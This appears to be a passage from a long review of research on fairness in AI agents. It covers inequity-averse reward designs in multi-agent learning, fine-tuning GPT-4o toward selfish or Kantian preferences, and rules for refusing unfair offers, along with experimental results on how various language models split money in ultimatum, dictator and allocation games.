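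A penalty in the reward can thus produce sharing with a party that cannot refuse, which the veto in the ultimatum game could not do. But the sharing would probably fade if the designer removed the penalty and continued training. The results also do not show that the agents formed a general representation of fair shares. They needed one less than a person would, because the designers let them see every player's running total.

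The agents also had practical weaknesses. Those averse to earning more than others were easy to exploit, and they achieved cooperation only when most of the group shared the aversion. Fining in Harvest was wasteful, since each fine destroyed as much reward as 51 apples provide.

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, pointed out that solving a social dilemma doesn't guarantee a fair result, and built fairness into the reward more directly. Each agent's reward is

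(ū/c) / (ε + |u/ū − 1|)

where u is the agent's own average earnings so far, ū is the average over all agents, c is the most an agent can earn in one step, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The numerator rewards the group for using its resources. The denominator penalises an agent for being far from the average in either direction. With an ε of 0.1, an agent exactly at the average gets six times as much as one that is 50% above or below it.

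In one test, four agents shared a resource that only one could occupy at a time. Among self-interested learners, the most successful agent held it about 88% of the time and the least successful never got it. Jiang and Lu's agents shared it more evenly than agents trained with any of the other rewards tested, including inequity aversion, and left it idle only slightly more often than the self-interested learners did. But the formula doesn't allow for reasons to depart from equality, so it would penalise an agent for having more than the average even if that agent had done all the work.

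Researchers are still building on the 2018 design. It requires agents to see what everyone else earns, a requirement *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) aims to remove. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) deals with games where players' positions differ and equal rewards may be a poor measure of fair treatment. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) adds altruism to the concern for fairness and uses inequity-averse agents as a baseline.

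### Training on the choices of an ideal agent

A language model already has tendencies when a designer starts work on it, and instructions may not be enough to change them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated far more than people do in several economic games and hardly changed its behavior when the payoffs changed. It still cooperated at high rates whether the prompt told it to be selfish or moral. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a small set of examples.

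They derived the examples from two explicit utility functions. One describes a selfish agent that maximises its own expected payoff. The other describes a moral agent that gives half its weight to its own payoff and half to a Kantian question, namely what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy:

U = (1 − κ) × (expected payoff given what others are likely to do) + κ × (payoff if the other player does the same)

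with κ (kappa) set to 0.5. Neither function contains any dislike of inequality.

Each agent learned from 400 examples of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before answering. In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. A selfish agent that moves second should always defect, since 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. But it should cooperate if it moves first, because the examples assume that 28% of people return cooperation and 11% cooperate even after a defection. Cooperating first therefore earns 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34, or 47.16, on average, and defecting first earns 43.72. A moral agent would also return cooperation when it moves second. Betraying a cooperator would gain it 9 points, but if both players followed the selfish agent's rule,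 they would average 62 instead of 81.

Each training example included the reasoning as well as the answer. Lu and colleagues then tested the tuned agents on new prisoner's dilemmas and on two games not in the training data, the trust game and the ultimatum game. In their ultimatum game, the proposer chose between an equal split of 50 each and an unequal one, which ranged from 60–40 to 85–15. If the responder refused, both players got 10.

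The agents differed from each other and from GPT-4o, but neither played as its utility function required. The selfish agent always offered the equal split, which could still have been selfish because it predicted that at least half of responders would refuse the unequal one. But when it was offered 15, it refused every time and took 10 instead, which was not selfish. In the trust game, it returned money 55% of the time although keeping it always paid more. It also cooperated whenever it moved first in a prisoner's dilemma, even when its own predictions made defecting much more profitable. Lu and colleagues suspect that this last error came from the training data, which included many cases in which cooperating first is the right answer.

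The moral agent departed from its theory in the ultimatum game too. Someone who is equally likely to be proposer or responder averages 50 points whether everyone offers 50–50 or everyone offers and accepts 60–40, so both rules score the same on the Kantian half of the utility function. The unequal offer scores higher on the selfish half as long as responders will probably accept it, and refusing an offer only loses points. Lu and colleagues therefore write that a Kantian player offers an unequal split and accepts anything. Their tuned agent always offered the equal split and accepted unequal ones only 49% of the time. It also predicted many refusals, which might reconcile its offers with the theory. But when the researchers removed the cues about the agent's identity from the prompt, it still offered equal splits even though it predicted that responders would accept unequal ones.

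Lu and colleagues also estimated the weights that best summarise each agent's choices. The table compares them with the weights behind the training examples.

| Weight | GPT-4o before tuning | Selfish agent, intended | Selfish agent, estimated | Moral agent, intended | Moral agent, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (being behind) | 0.04 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| β (being ahead) | 0.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
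| κ (Kantian concern) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The moral agent's κ came close to its target, while the selfish agent's moved away from zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that the selfish agent's result may have arisen because the estimate is unreliable when an agent expects others to behave as it does, and because the training set was small. Both agents also kept some aversion to being ahead, although their intended utility gave them no reason for it. The simplest explanation is that training on 400 examples weakened but did not remove a tendency GPT-4o already had.

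The tuning did change behavior outside the games. When Lu and colleagues had the agents set prices against a competitor, with a prompt that stressed competition, the selfish agent charged the price that game theory predicts for self-interested firms. The moral agent charged less, and untuned GPT-4o charged more. So the tuned agents learned something more general than answers to prisoner's dilemmas, but they didn't learn the utility function used to generate their training examples. The moral agent's equal offers look fair, but they don't follow from the principle it had supposedly learned.

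### Training by refusing unfair offers

People can also teach an AI by how they respond to it. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether people would give up money to make an AI fair. In their first experiment, 213 people recruited online responded to 24 offers in an ultimatum game over $10. They were told half of the offers came from other people and half from an AI. About half of the participants were also told their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session.

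These participants refused offers of $1 to $3 more often than the control group did, and accepted fairer offers at about the same rate. They might have done this only to get better offers for themselves later. The second experiment, with about 335 people, therefore added a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group also refused more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as the people who expected to meet the AI themselves.

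Refusing $3 cost a participant at most 15 cents, because the experimenters paid only 5% of the earnings from one randomly chosen round. Treiman and colleagues suggest that participants may also have hoped for a favour in return, since they were training an AI for others while others trained one for them. The training groups saw a webcam icon in every round, and some participants may have been stricter because they felt watched.

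No one told the participants how the AI would learn, either, and this strongly affects what it would learn. Suppose it learns to make whatever offer earns it the most. If people normally accept an offer of $3 out of $10 in 80% of cases, that offer earns the AI $5.60 on average, more than the $5 it gets from an equal split that everyone accepts. If they accept it in only 60% of cases while training the AI, it earns $4.20, and the AI learns to offer half. This AI has learned only what its trainers would accept, so its offers would fall again if it went on learning from people who had stopped trying to teach it. An AI that copied the participants' own decisions would instead learn to refuse low offers more often than people ordinarily do. Either way, the training data would not be a plain record of how people bargain, because people behave differently when they know they are teaching.

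### A rule for refusing

A designer can instead decide in advance how an agent will answer an unfair offer. The simplest rule is to refuse every deal that gives the agent less than its fair share, even when refusing leaves it worse off. If others know the rule, they gain nothing by making unfair offers.

The trouble is that this destroys the whole deal even when the other side offered in good faith what it thought was fair. A gentler rule is to accept unfair offers some of the time, just rarely enough that the proposer would have done better by being fair. Suppose a fair deal would give each side 10, and the proposer offers one that gives itself 15 and the responder 4. If the responder accepts with a probability of exactly 2/3, the proposer expects 2/3 × 15, or 10, the same as from the fair deal. The responder should therefore accept slightly less often than that. At 65%, the proposer expects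 9.75 and has no reason to make the offer. In general, the acceptance probability has to be below

proposer's gain from the fair deal / proposer's gain from the offered deal

If the responder accepts 65% of the time, its expected payoff is 2.60, which is more than the zero it would get by always refusing but less than the 4 it would get by always accepting. It gives up 1.40 on average to make the unfair offer unprofitable. This is worthwhile only if proposers know about the rule and take it into account, because the responder would earn more by always accepting if the proposer would make the same offer regardless.

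The following table applies the rule to the $10 ultimatum game, assuming that $5 each is fair. The last column repeats the human acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes.

| Offer to responder | Acceptance rate must be below | Responder's average at that rate | Human acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83.3% | $3.33 | 79% |
| $3 | 71.4% | $2.14 | 45% |
| $2 | 62.5% | $1.25 | 27% |
| $1 | 55.6% | $0.56 | 20% |

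People accept $4 offers at a rate just below the limit, but they refuse $1 offers far more often than deterrence requires. An agent following the gentler rule would accept more deals than people do and still leave proposers better off offering half. Its acceptance rate should also fall further below the limit as offers get worse, so that greedier proposers always lose more.

The rule assumes that the responder knows what the deal is worth to the proposer, which gives the proposer a reason to lie. In the earlier example, a proposer who really gains 15 might convince the responder that it gains only 11. The responder would then accept up to 10/11 of the time, and the proposer would expect about 13.6 instead of the 10 it would get from a fair deal.

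If a responder can secure $5 by refusing low offers often enough, it might also be able to secure $8, which raises the question of why it should stop at half. Defenders of the rule answer that an agent that reasons the same way would also demand $8, and the two would usually end up with nothing, whereas both can agree to an equal split. This is a good answer for agents that reason alike, but it is much weaker when the other party would simply give in.

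Both rules have a more basic limitation, which is that they cover how an agent responds to unfair treatment but not how it treats someone who can't retaliate. An agent that enforced its own fair share perfectly could still keep everything in a dictator game. To protect the powerless, the designer would have to make their share part of the agent's goal, as the penalty in the reward does. Some people who discuss these rules hesitate to go that far, because the agent would then have to give things up for any stranger it affected, including one whose aims its designers find worthless. This is a real drawback, but without some concern of this kind, the agent would be fair only to those who can retaliate.

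### When two fair agents disagree

The rules for refusing also need a standard of what is fair, and the other side may use a different one. Suppose a proposer sincerely believes it deserves $6 out of $10 and the responder believes in equal shares. If both insist, they never make a deal. If the responder instead accepts the $4 offer slightly less than 83% of the time, they lose only about one deal in six.

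The disagreement can do more damage when agents learn their norms in training. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) considers agents that are trained separately, for example by two companies, and then have to negotiate with each other. Suppose one arrangement gives one agent 4 and the other 1, while a second gives each agent 2. The agents get nothing unless they choose the same arrangement. An agent trained to maximise the total picks the first, which adds up to 5 rather than 4, and an agent trained to favour equality picks the second. Neither norm is biased towards a particular player, and neither agent is trying to exploit the other, but they can still get nothing round after round.

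Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents in several games and then swapped the partners. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, agents that had not trained together usually cooperated. In games with several reasonable ways to share the gains, agents did somewhat worse with a new partner that had the same norm, and much worse with one that had a different norm.

One of these games shows how enforcing fairness can backfire. Two players collect coins on a grid. They earn the most in total by always collecting a particular kind of coin together, but this benefits one player more than the other. Under a norm that gives weight to equality, the player who benefits less may sometimes take a coin alone to make up the difference. An agent trained to maximise the total sometimes treated this as cheating and punished it.

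As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a list of acceptable norms instead of one. When such an agent notices that its partner is following another norm on the list, it picks again from the list instead of punishing the partner. Cooperation improved considerably even when only one of the two agents was flexible in this way. But a flexible agent can be exploited, because it will end up following whichever acceptable norm a stubborn partner insists on. A designer who expects to meet flexible agents therefore has a reason to build a stubborn one. The method also relies on a list of norms written in advance, and on each agent knowing what the other earns.

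### Giving fairly and enforcing fairness

An agent with built-in fairness may also change how the people around it treat each other. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to work out whether such an agent does more good by making fair offers or by refusing unfair ones. They did not test this in an experiment with people.

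The model has 100 simulated humans who always propose and 100 who always respond. Proposers offer either half of the sum or a tenth. Responders either insist on half or accept a tenth. The humans tend to copy others in the same role who earn more, including AI agents, and occasionally switch strategy at random. The AI agents never change strategy. Some always offer half, and others refuse anything less than half.

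AI agents that refuse low offers did far more for fairness than those that always offered half. When the humans copied success only loosely, one such agent was enough to bring about fair offers and high demands among nearly all of them. When the humans copied success very closely, it took about 58 agents that refuse low offers, and agents that always offered half had no effect.

The payoffs explain most of the difference. An AI that offers half to everyone gives the same amount to responders who insist on half as to those who would accept a tenth. The less demanding responders also collect the low offers that some humans make, so they earn more and others copy them. A strict AI responder, in contrast, rejects low offers, so proposers earn less by making them.

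The figure of 58 is less certain than the direction of the result. If all the human responders accepted low offers, a proposer who offered a tenth would earn 0.9 × 100/158, or 0.57, on average with 58 strict AI agents, compared with 0.50 for offering half. Based on earnings alone, offering half would be better only with more than 80 strict agents. The figure of 58 must therefore depend on how the model simulates copying and random changes, and real people may not copy a machine as the simulated humans do.

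Song and colleagues then designed an AI proposer that offers half only to responders who insist on it, and a tenth to everyone else. About eight of these were enough even when the humans copied success very closely, because demanding responders now earned more than undemanding ones. When the size of the offers and other settings varied, fairness took over almost completely in about half of the cases, compared with 88% for the simpler agents. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the tests of the simpler agents included many cases with both AI proposers and strict AI responders. The model also assumes that the AI always knows in advance what each person will accept.

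An agent of this kind could hardly count as fair itself. It pays people the least they will accept, and it makes the population fairer only because the people it underpays learn to demand more. Anyone who couldn't refuse would keep receiving a tenth.

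## How fairly language models divide money

Most language models have no explicit penalty for inequality or fixed rule for refusing low offers, so researchers study how they divide money by describing the standard games to them and recording their answers. These answers vary too much between models to summarize in a single figure. The main studies of the ultimatum and dictator games tested models released between 2023 and late 2025, and by October 2026 the leading companies had released newer ones.

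### Offers and demands in the ultimatum game

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game. The newest was GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, and the other five were small enough to run on a laptop. Each model stated how much to keep and how much to give when it was the proposer, and the lowest share to accept when it was the responder. Araujo and Uhlig varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other side was a person or another AI. They put each version of the question to each model at least 50 times, starting afresh each time.

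| Model | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three kinds: profit-maximising, with tiny offers and almost no minimum demand; human-like, with offers near half; and over-generous, with offers well above half. Most models gave more than one kind of answer, depending on the stake and the players. When the DeepSeek model played for itself against another AI, it offered about 54% of $10, but its offer fell by some 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the sum, to around 6% of $10,000. It offered a person about half at every stake. When it advised a person facing an AI, it recommended offering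 about 10%.

A stable dislike of inequality would not produce this pattern. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, every term grows in proportion to the sum being divided, so the best share to offer should be the same for $10 and $10,000. People's offers don't fit this prediction perfectly either, but they seldom range from half to almost nothing.

Llama 3.3's average of 44% is even more misleading, because the model rarely offered anything close to it. With $10 to divide, it offered another AI about 92% when playing for itself and about 7% when advising a person. This may be because keeping money for a user counts as helpful, whereas an assistant has no obvious use for money of its own. But Mistral was slightly more generous when it advised a person, so this can't be a general rule.

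### Whether fear of refusal explains the generosity

Each model had to write a short explanation before giving its figures. When explaining generous offers, the models often treated refusal as the main risk and a bigger offer as a way to reduce it. They often mentioned fairness too, but mostly as a way of getting the offer accepted. Mistral once advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, saying this made a deal more likely.

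On this evidence, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models made offers to secure acceptance rather than to earn as much as possible. They warn that a model's written explanation doesn't prove what produced its offer, and some of their results support this. Many models moved away from equal splits when the stake or opponent changed but still used the language of fairness. Some also misused game theory in their explanations, for instance by recommending tit-for-tat in a game played only once.

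Fear of refusal is a poor reason to offer more than half. In the human data that Yudkowsky quotes, offering $5 out of $10 earns the proposer $4.80 on average, while offering $6 can't earn more than $4. A proposer that wants to earn the most money should offer $9 rather than $5 only if it thinks an equal split has less than a one in five chance of being accepted. Such pessimism is hard to understand given how little the models themselves would accept. Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92% of $10, but as the responder it would have accepted about 2% from another AI.

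Inequity aversion doesn't explain these offers either, since giving more than half leaves the proposer with less money than an equal split would, and less than the other party gets. The over-generous offers may reflect bad strategic reasoning or a habit of putting the other party first. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that post-training made the models too accommodating, but they did not compare them with versions from before that training.

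They also estimate how much money the models' offers lost. GPT-5 mini, the closest to the textbook prediction, gave up only 8% of the possible payoff when it played for itself against another AI, but about 60% against people, because many of its offers were too low for people to accept. These estimates assume that a person accepts any offer of at least 25% and refuses anything less, so a proposer who splits the money equally would lose a third of what they could have kept. But real people refuse offers of 30% so often that proposers earn more by splitting equally. The estimated losses are therefore convincing for offers far above half, but not for equal splits.

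### Separating caution from generosity

A more direct way to test for caution is to compare a model's ultimatum offers with what it gives in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. The difference indicates how much of the ultimatum offer came from caution, while the amount given in the dictator game reflects generosity or habit. Even a generous proposer should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game, because the risk of refusal can only add a reason to give.

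Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, made this comparison with ten models between February 2025 and January 2026. They adapted the instructions from an ultimatum game experiment with villagers in Northeast India and added a stake of 200,000 rupees to the original stakes, which ranged from 20 to 20,000. Each model answered up to 300 times for each stake in each game. The table gives the simple average over the five stakes.

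| Model | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

The model names are the ones Polachek and colleagues use in their text. Their technical appendix lists GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 instead of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so it is unclear which versions they tested.

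Only the first five models offered more when the other player could refuse. Most of Opus's offer in the ultimatum game looks like caution about being refused, because it gave almost nothing as dictator. DeepSeek-R1 also gave almost nothing as dictator, and in the reasoning it wrote before its ultimatum offers, it weighed how little it could offer without being refused. GPT-5.1 gave on average about three quarters as much when the other player couldn't refuse, so caution explains much less of its ultimatum offer.

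The other five models gave more in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say, than in the ultimatum game, where the responder can leave them with nothing. Polachek and colleagues infer that these models don't understand the strategic difference between the games. That may be right, but the instructions also differed. Both versions included the advice that the lowest offer would earn the model the most money, but the ultimatum version added a long argument that a responder interested in money should accept any positive offer. A model that took this literally would treat a low offer as low-risk, and the repeated advice may have pushed its offers below what it gave as dictator.

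The instructions also change what counts as a human-like offer. The villagers offered 19% on average, below the usual 40 to 50%, because the original experimenters worded the instructions to encourage low offers. The villagers' offers fell from 24% of the smallest sum to 12% of the largest, although only 24 proposers faced the largest. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the stake rose.

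Some of the models' answers are hard to explain as any kind of concern for the other player. As dictator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees every time, but exactly a fifth of 2,000. Most models also made smaller ultimatum offers when told they already had 493 rupees, a condition that made no significant difference to the villagers' offers. A proposer that counted its existing wealth as part of the gap between the players would have a reason to give more.

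### Estimating a model's dislike of inequality

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated the weights that Gemma-7B, a small Google model from 2024, places on being behind (α) and being ahead (β). They had it divide sums of 2 to 10 in whole units and repeated each version of the task 100 times.

They estimated α from Gemma's answers as responder. They looked for the lowest offer that it accepted more than half the time. If s is that offer's share of the sum, Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives

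α = s / (1 − 2s)

They estimated β from Gemma's average offer as proposer, reading a larger offer as a stronger dislike of being ahead.

The reported values for Gemma are about 0.454 for α and 0.542 for β. The values cited as typical for people are 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β, so Gemma's choices reverse the usual human order, with β larger than α. Lu and colleagues also estimated a larger β than α for GPT-4o before they retrained it.

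Gemma's reported α of 0.454 seems inconsistent with its reported behaviour. Corazzini and colleagues write that Gemma accepted any positive offer. But with that α, accepting $1 out of $10 would be worth 1 − 0.454 × 8, or −2.63, so Gemma should refuse it, along with any other offer below about 24%. If Gemma did accept $1 out of $10, its α can't be above 1/8. The reversal would then be even stronger than the reported figures suggest, but 0.454 would describe Gemma's responses poorly.

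A β of 0.542 is just above one half, the point at which the formula's dictator switches from keeping everything to sharing equally. With $10 to divide, keeping everything would be worth 4.58 to Gemma and an equal split 5, so the formula predicts that Gemma will give exactly half. With a β of 0.49, it predicts that Gemma will give nothing. Corazzini and colleagues report no margin of error for β, so their estimate is not a reliable basis for predicting whether a model would share equally or keep everything.

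The formula fits Gemma's offers fairly well. An odd sum can't be split equally in whole units, and with these weights the best offer is half the sum, rounded down. If the sums included every whole number from 2 to 10, such offers would average about 46% of the sum. Gemma's averages were between 46 and 48% in the versions where Corazzini and colleagues gave the players male or female names. But a model that had only learned to answer with roughly half would average about the same.

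Another weakness of estimating β from ultimatum offers is that caution also raises them. Gifts in the dictator game would have been a better source.

Not all language models show this reversal. Mistral 7B demanded 47% on average in Araujo and Uhlig's study, which implies a very large α. Gemma's generous offers and low demands might also come from training that makes a model agreeable, since an agreeable player gives freely and accepts what it is offered.

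### Punishing unfairness towards others

A model that accepts unfair offers may still object when somebody else receives one. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a costly third-party punishment game. One player divides 30 points with a second, who has to accept the result. The splits ranged from 15–15 to 20–10. An observer has 10 points and can give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero.

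Liu and colleagues compared 1,017 people with the same number of simulated participants for each of four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, in versions from January 2024 to May 2025. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models punished more often than people overall. Their punishment rate jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. It usually fell less than the human rate as the cost rose. The two models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other two. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing was more expensive.

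Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't predict the jump at 16–14. With three players, the formula averages the gaps between the observer and each of the others. If punishing is free, the observer's net gain from it is 2.5α − 5β after a 15–15 split, 3α − 5β after 16–14 and 5α − 5β after 20–10. Only a fifth of the total increase comes at the first step, because the formula ignores the gap between the other two players. A simple rule that any unequal split deserves punishment fits the models' choices better.

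The models' indifference to cost is harder to interpret. Each point was worth only 0.01 yuan to the human participants, so punishing never cost them more than 0.09 yuan, but they still took the price into account. The models had nothing at stake, so their choices show only that the stated price had little influence on their answers.

Liu and colleagues argue that something like emotion drove the punishment. In the main study, they asked people and models to rate how they felt about each split, and negative ratings went with more punishment. Punishment became less common when they dropped these questions, so the questions affected the choices, perhaps only by drawing attention to the unfairness. That would not require an emotional state in the model. The models also played simulated participants with the ages, genders and personality scores of real people, so the results don't exactly describe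 the models' ordinary answers.

### Dividing goods among other people

In the studies so far, the model either received a share or punished someone. A person might also ask a model to divide things among others, such as a dead parent's belongings among the children. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They told each model how much each person valued each object and asked it to allocate the objects fairly, without defining "fairly".

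The researchers scored the results in two ways. Total welfare is the sum of the values people place on their own shares. The other score measures whether anyone would still envy another person's share after one object was removed from it. A perfect score means that nobody would, and a score of 35% means that someone values their own share at only 35% of what would be left of another person's.

Suppose Ann values each of four objects at 10 and Ben values each of them at 6. Giving Ann everything produces the highest possible total, 40, but Ben gets nothing and envies her, so the division scores zero on envy-freeness. Giving them two objects each produces a total of 32, 80% of the maximum, and neither envies the other.

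The models tended to favour Ann. On average they reached 92 to 94% of the highest possible total, but on the envy measure GPT-4o scored only 35%, Claude 36% and Gemini 17%. A standard algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values instead of their sum scored 100% on the envy measure and still reached 86% of the maximum total. The models' allocations became more unequal as people differed more in how highly they valued the objects overall. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, likewise found that models favour total welfare when nobody asks for fairness, and Cookson and colleagues found that they do so even when asked to be fair.

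This doesn't necessarily mean that the models understand fairness as the greatest total. The instructions didn't let them reason in writing, and the highest total is easier to find than a division without envy. Finding the highest total only requires giving each object to whoever values it most, while avoiding envy requires comparing whole shares. When Cookson and colleagues listed everyone's values object by object, which makes it easier to see who values each object most, Claude and Gemini came closer to the maximum total.

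Difficulty is only part of the explanation. When Cookson and colleagues presented the envy condition as a mathematical problem without mentioning fairness, GPT-4o and Gemini kept satisfying it to about the same degree even when people's valuations differed widely. Both models could evidently do more to avoid envy than they did when asked to be fair. All three models also did better on real cases from Spliddit, a website that people used to divide goods, so the low scores partly reflect how the researchers generated their artificial cases.

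### The same models in different tasks

A more recent study complicates the impression these results might give, that models are generous with their own share and careless about other people's. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) assigned each model a share of ten objects divided between it and three others, and asked whether it accepted the share or wanted to swap. They compared the answers with those of 150 people who saw the same cases. The newest model tested, GPT-5.6-Terra, is much closer to current systems than the models in the other studies.

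The models were generally stricter about their own share than people were. In one set of comparisons, people found their share acceptable 73% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra only 30%. Every model accepted over 80% of the swaps that would have left neither side worse off, while people accepted fewer than half. But most models never agreed to a swap that helped someone else at their own expense, though a substantial fraction of people did.

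Gemini 2.5 Pro gave away 22% on average as dictator in Polachek and colleagues' study, but in this one it was more likely than people to choose swaps that benefited only itself. Both results are valid, because each records how the model answers a particular question. Such results can help people predict what a model will do in the same task, sometimes quite well. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, the stake and the types of player accounted for 84 to 94% of the variation in offers for four of the six models, but only 29% for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral.

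A model's average on one task is a poor guide to what it will do on another, and it doesn't show why the model answered as it did. A strong dislike of having more than the other player would explain the 49% that GPT-4 gave away in the dictator game about as well as a habit of answering "half" would.

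## Tests that separate a general disposition from a response to cues

A model with a general concern for fairness should divide money the same way when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the name of the currency, and differently when a relevant one changes, such as whether the other party has already been paid. Most published tests change only irrelevant details. A model that always answers "half" would pass them, so failing these tests is usually more informative than passing them.

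### Changing the instructions around the game

Chatbots usually receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game under eight system prompts. Most of the models were small or fairly old, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku. One prompt was empty, three were very short, and four were longer prompts from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots. In other runs, the researchers changed the amount to be split, or replaced dollars with other currencies, litres of water or kilograms of rice. They used ten neutral wordings of the request and repeated each ten times.

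In nearly all conditions, the most common answer was an equal split, and the short system prompts made little difference. But the DeepSeek and Grok prompts made GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash markedly more generous. These are general-purpose chatbot prompts, which give a model no obvious reason to treat the recipient better.

The changes of unit are harder to interpret, because ten bitcoins are worth far more than ten dollars and a dictator might reasonably give a different share of them. Comparing "BTC" with "Bitcoin" avoids this problem, since both name the same currency, and Gemini gave away much more when the request used "BTC". This is the study's clearest sign of a response to cues. Some of Gemini's erratic results could be recording errors, though, because each model had to convert its own written answer into figures.

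Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split in every condition, so its answer didn't depend on any of these cues. But a fixed habit of answering "half" would produce the same result, and Einwiller and colleagues didn't test a condition in which an equal division required a different answer.

In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma (2026) varied both the dictator's character and the situation. The models, mostly from 2024, included GPT-4o and several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. In each trial, Ma gave the model a random age, gender, income, occupation and personality type. The recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the model would meet after the game.

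The characters had no consistent effect. Wealthier characters gave more in the Llama and Gemma models but less in the Phi and Qwen models. The situation had a more consistent effect. Most models gave more to friends than to strangers, and eight out of ten gave more to a stranger they would meet afterwards, as people do.

Ma faults the models because their characters' age or income didn't affect giving as it does in people. This is a serious flaw if the models are standing in for human subjects, but it is weak evidence about whether they are fair. Being 43 rather than 34 is no reason to share less, while friendship or a future meeting might be a reason to share more.

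In some trials the dictator could also take money from the recipient, and this lowered the average transfer in most models. A purely selfish dictator would produce the same drop, because it would give nothing when it could only give and take as much as possible when it could take. The drop alone therefore doesn't establish a framing effect. A better measure would be how many dictators still give something when taking is allowed.

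Arithmetic mistakes also complicate these tests. Ma analysed only the trials where the model calculated the payoffs correctly. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 96% of its trials, but the smallest Qwen model did so in only 5%, so the results for that model describe a small and possibly unusual fraction of its answers.

### Telling a model to be greedy

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*. They told agents to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them bargain over $10. The responder could refuse up to four offers and wait for a better one, but if it also refused the fifth, both sides got nothing. Six models played 2,700 games in total.

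Agents told to be fair chose a fair opening strategy in 848 of 900 games, and agents told to be greedy chose a greedy one in 896 of 899. This shows that fairness in these models is a default that whoever writes the instructions can replace, so it gives the other party in a negotiation little protection. It doesn't show that the models' usual fairness is only a response to cues, because an instruction to be greedy gives an assistant a reason to bargain greedily. A person asked by an experimenter to play a greedy buyer would probably do the same.

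The greedy proposers received 60 to 64% of the money on average, less than the 70% minimum that Yadav and colleagues had set for a greedy person. The researchers suspect that post-training for cooperation kept the agents from taking more. If so, the agents remained somewhat fair even when told to be greedy.

Their later check on newer models suggests a simpler explanation, at least for Claude Opus 4.8, whose behavior looks more like fairness grounded in incentives than a leftover concern for the other side. Although they write that the greedy version of Opus proposed equal splits to fair and greedy responders, their figures show that it opened by claiming at least 70% and reached an equal split only around the fifth and last round. When the agents had no extra instructions about how to reason, the offers that responders refused averaged $2.50. An agent would produce this average if its offers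 of $1, $2, $3 and $4 were refused and its final offer of $5 was accepted. Against a selfless responder, Opus kept 89 or 90% and closed the deal in the first round. So it seems to have given way only to responders who refused, and only just before another refusal would have left it with nothing.

The smaller GPT-5.4 nano behaved more strangely. When a selfless proposer played a greedy responder, they agreed in only three of ten games, and in all three the proposer kept the whole $10. Nearly all the offers that the responder refused would have given it at least $6. The model most likely lost track of whose share was whose, in which case these results are not evidence of how fair it is.

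Each condition in this check had only ten games. Yadav and colleagues also corrected their main study in October 2026, withdrawing a claim that greedy proposers behaved more like humans when they departed from their assigned character. The mistake came partly from comparisons with strategies that no agent had used.

### Proposing a division or choosing from a list

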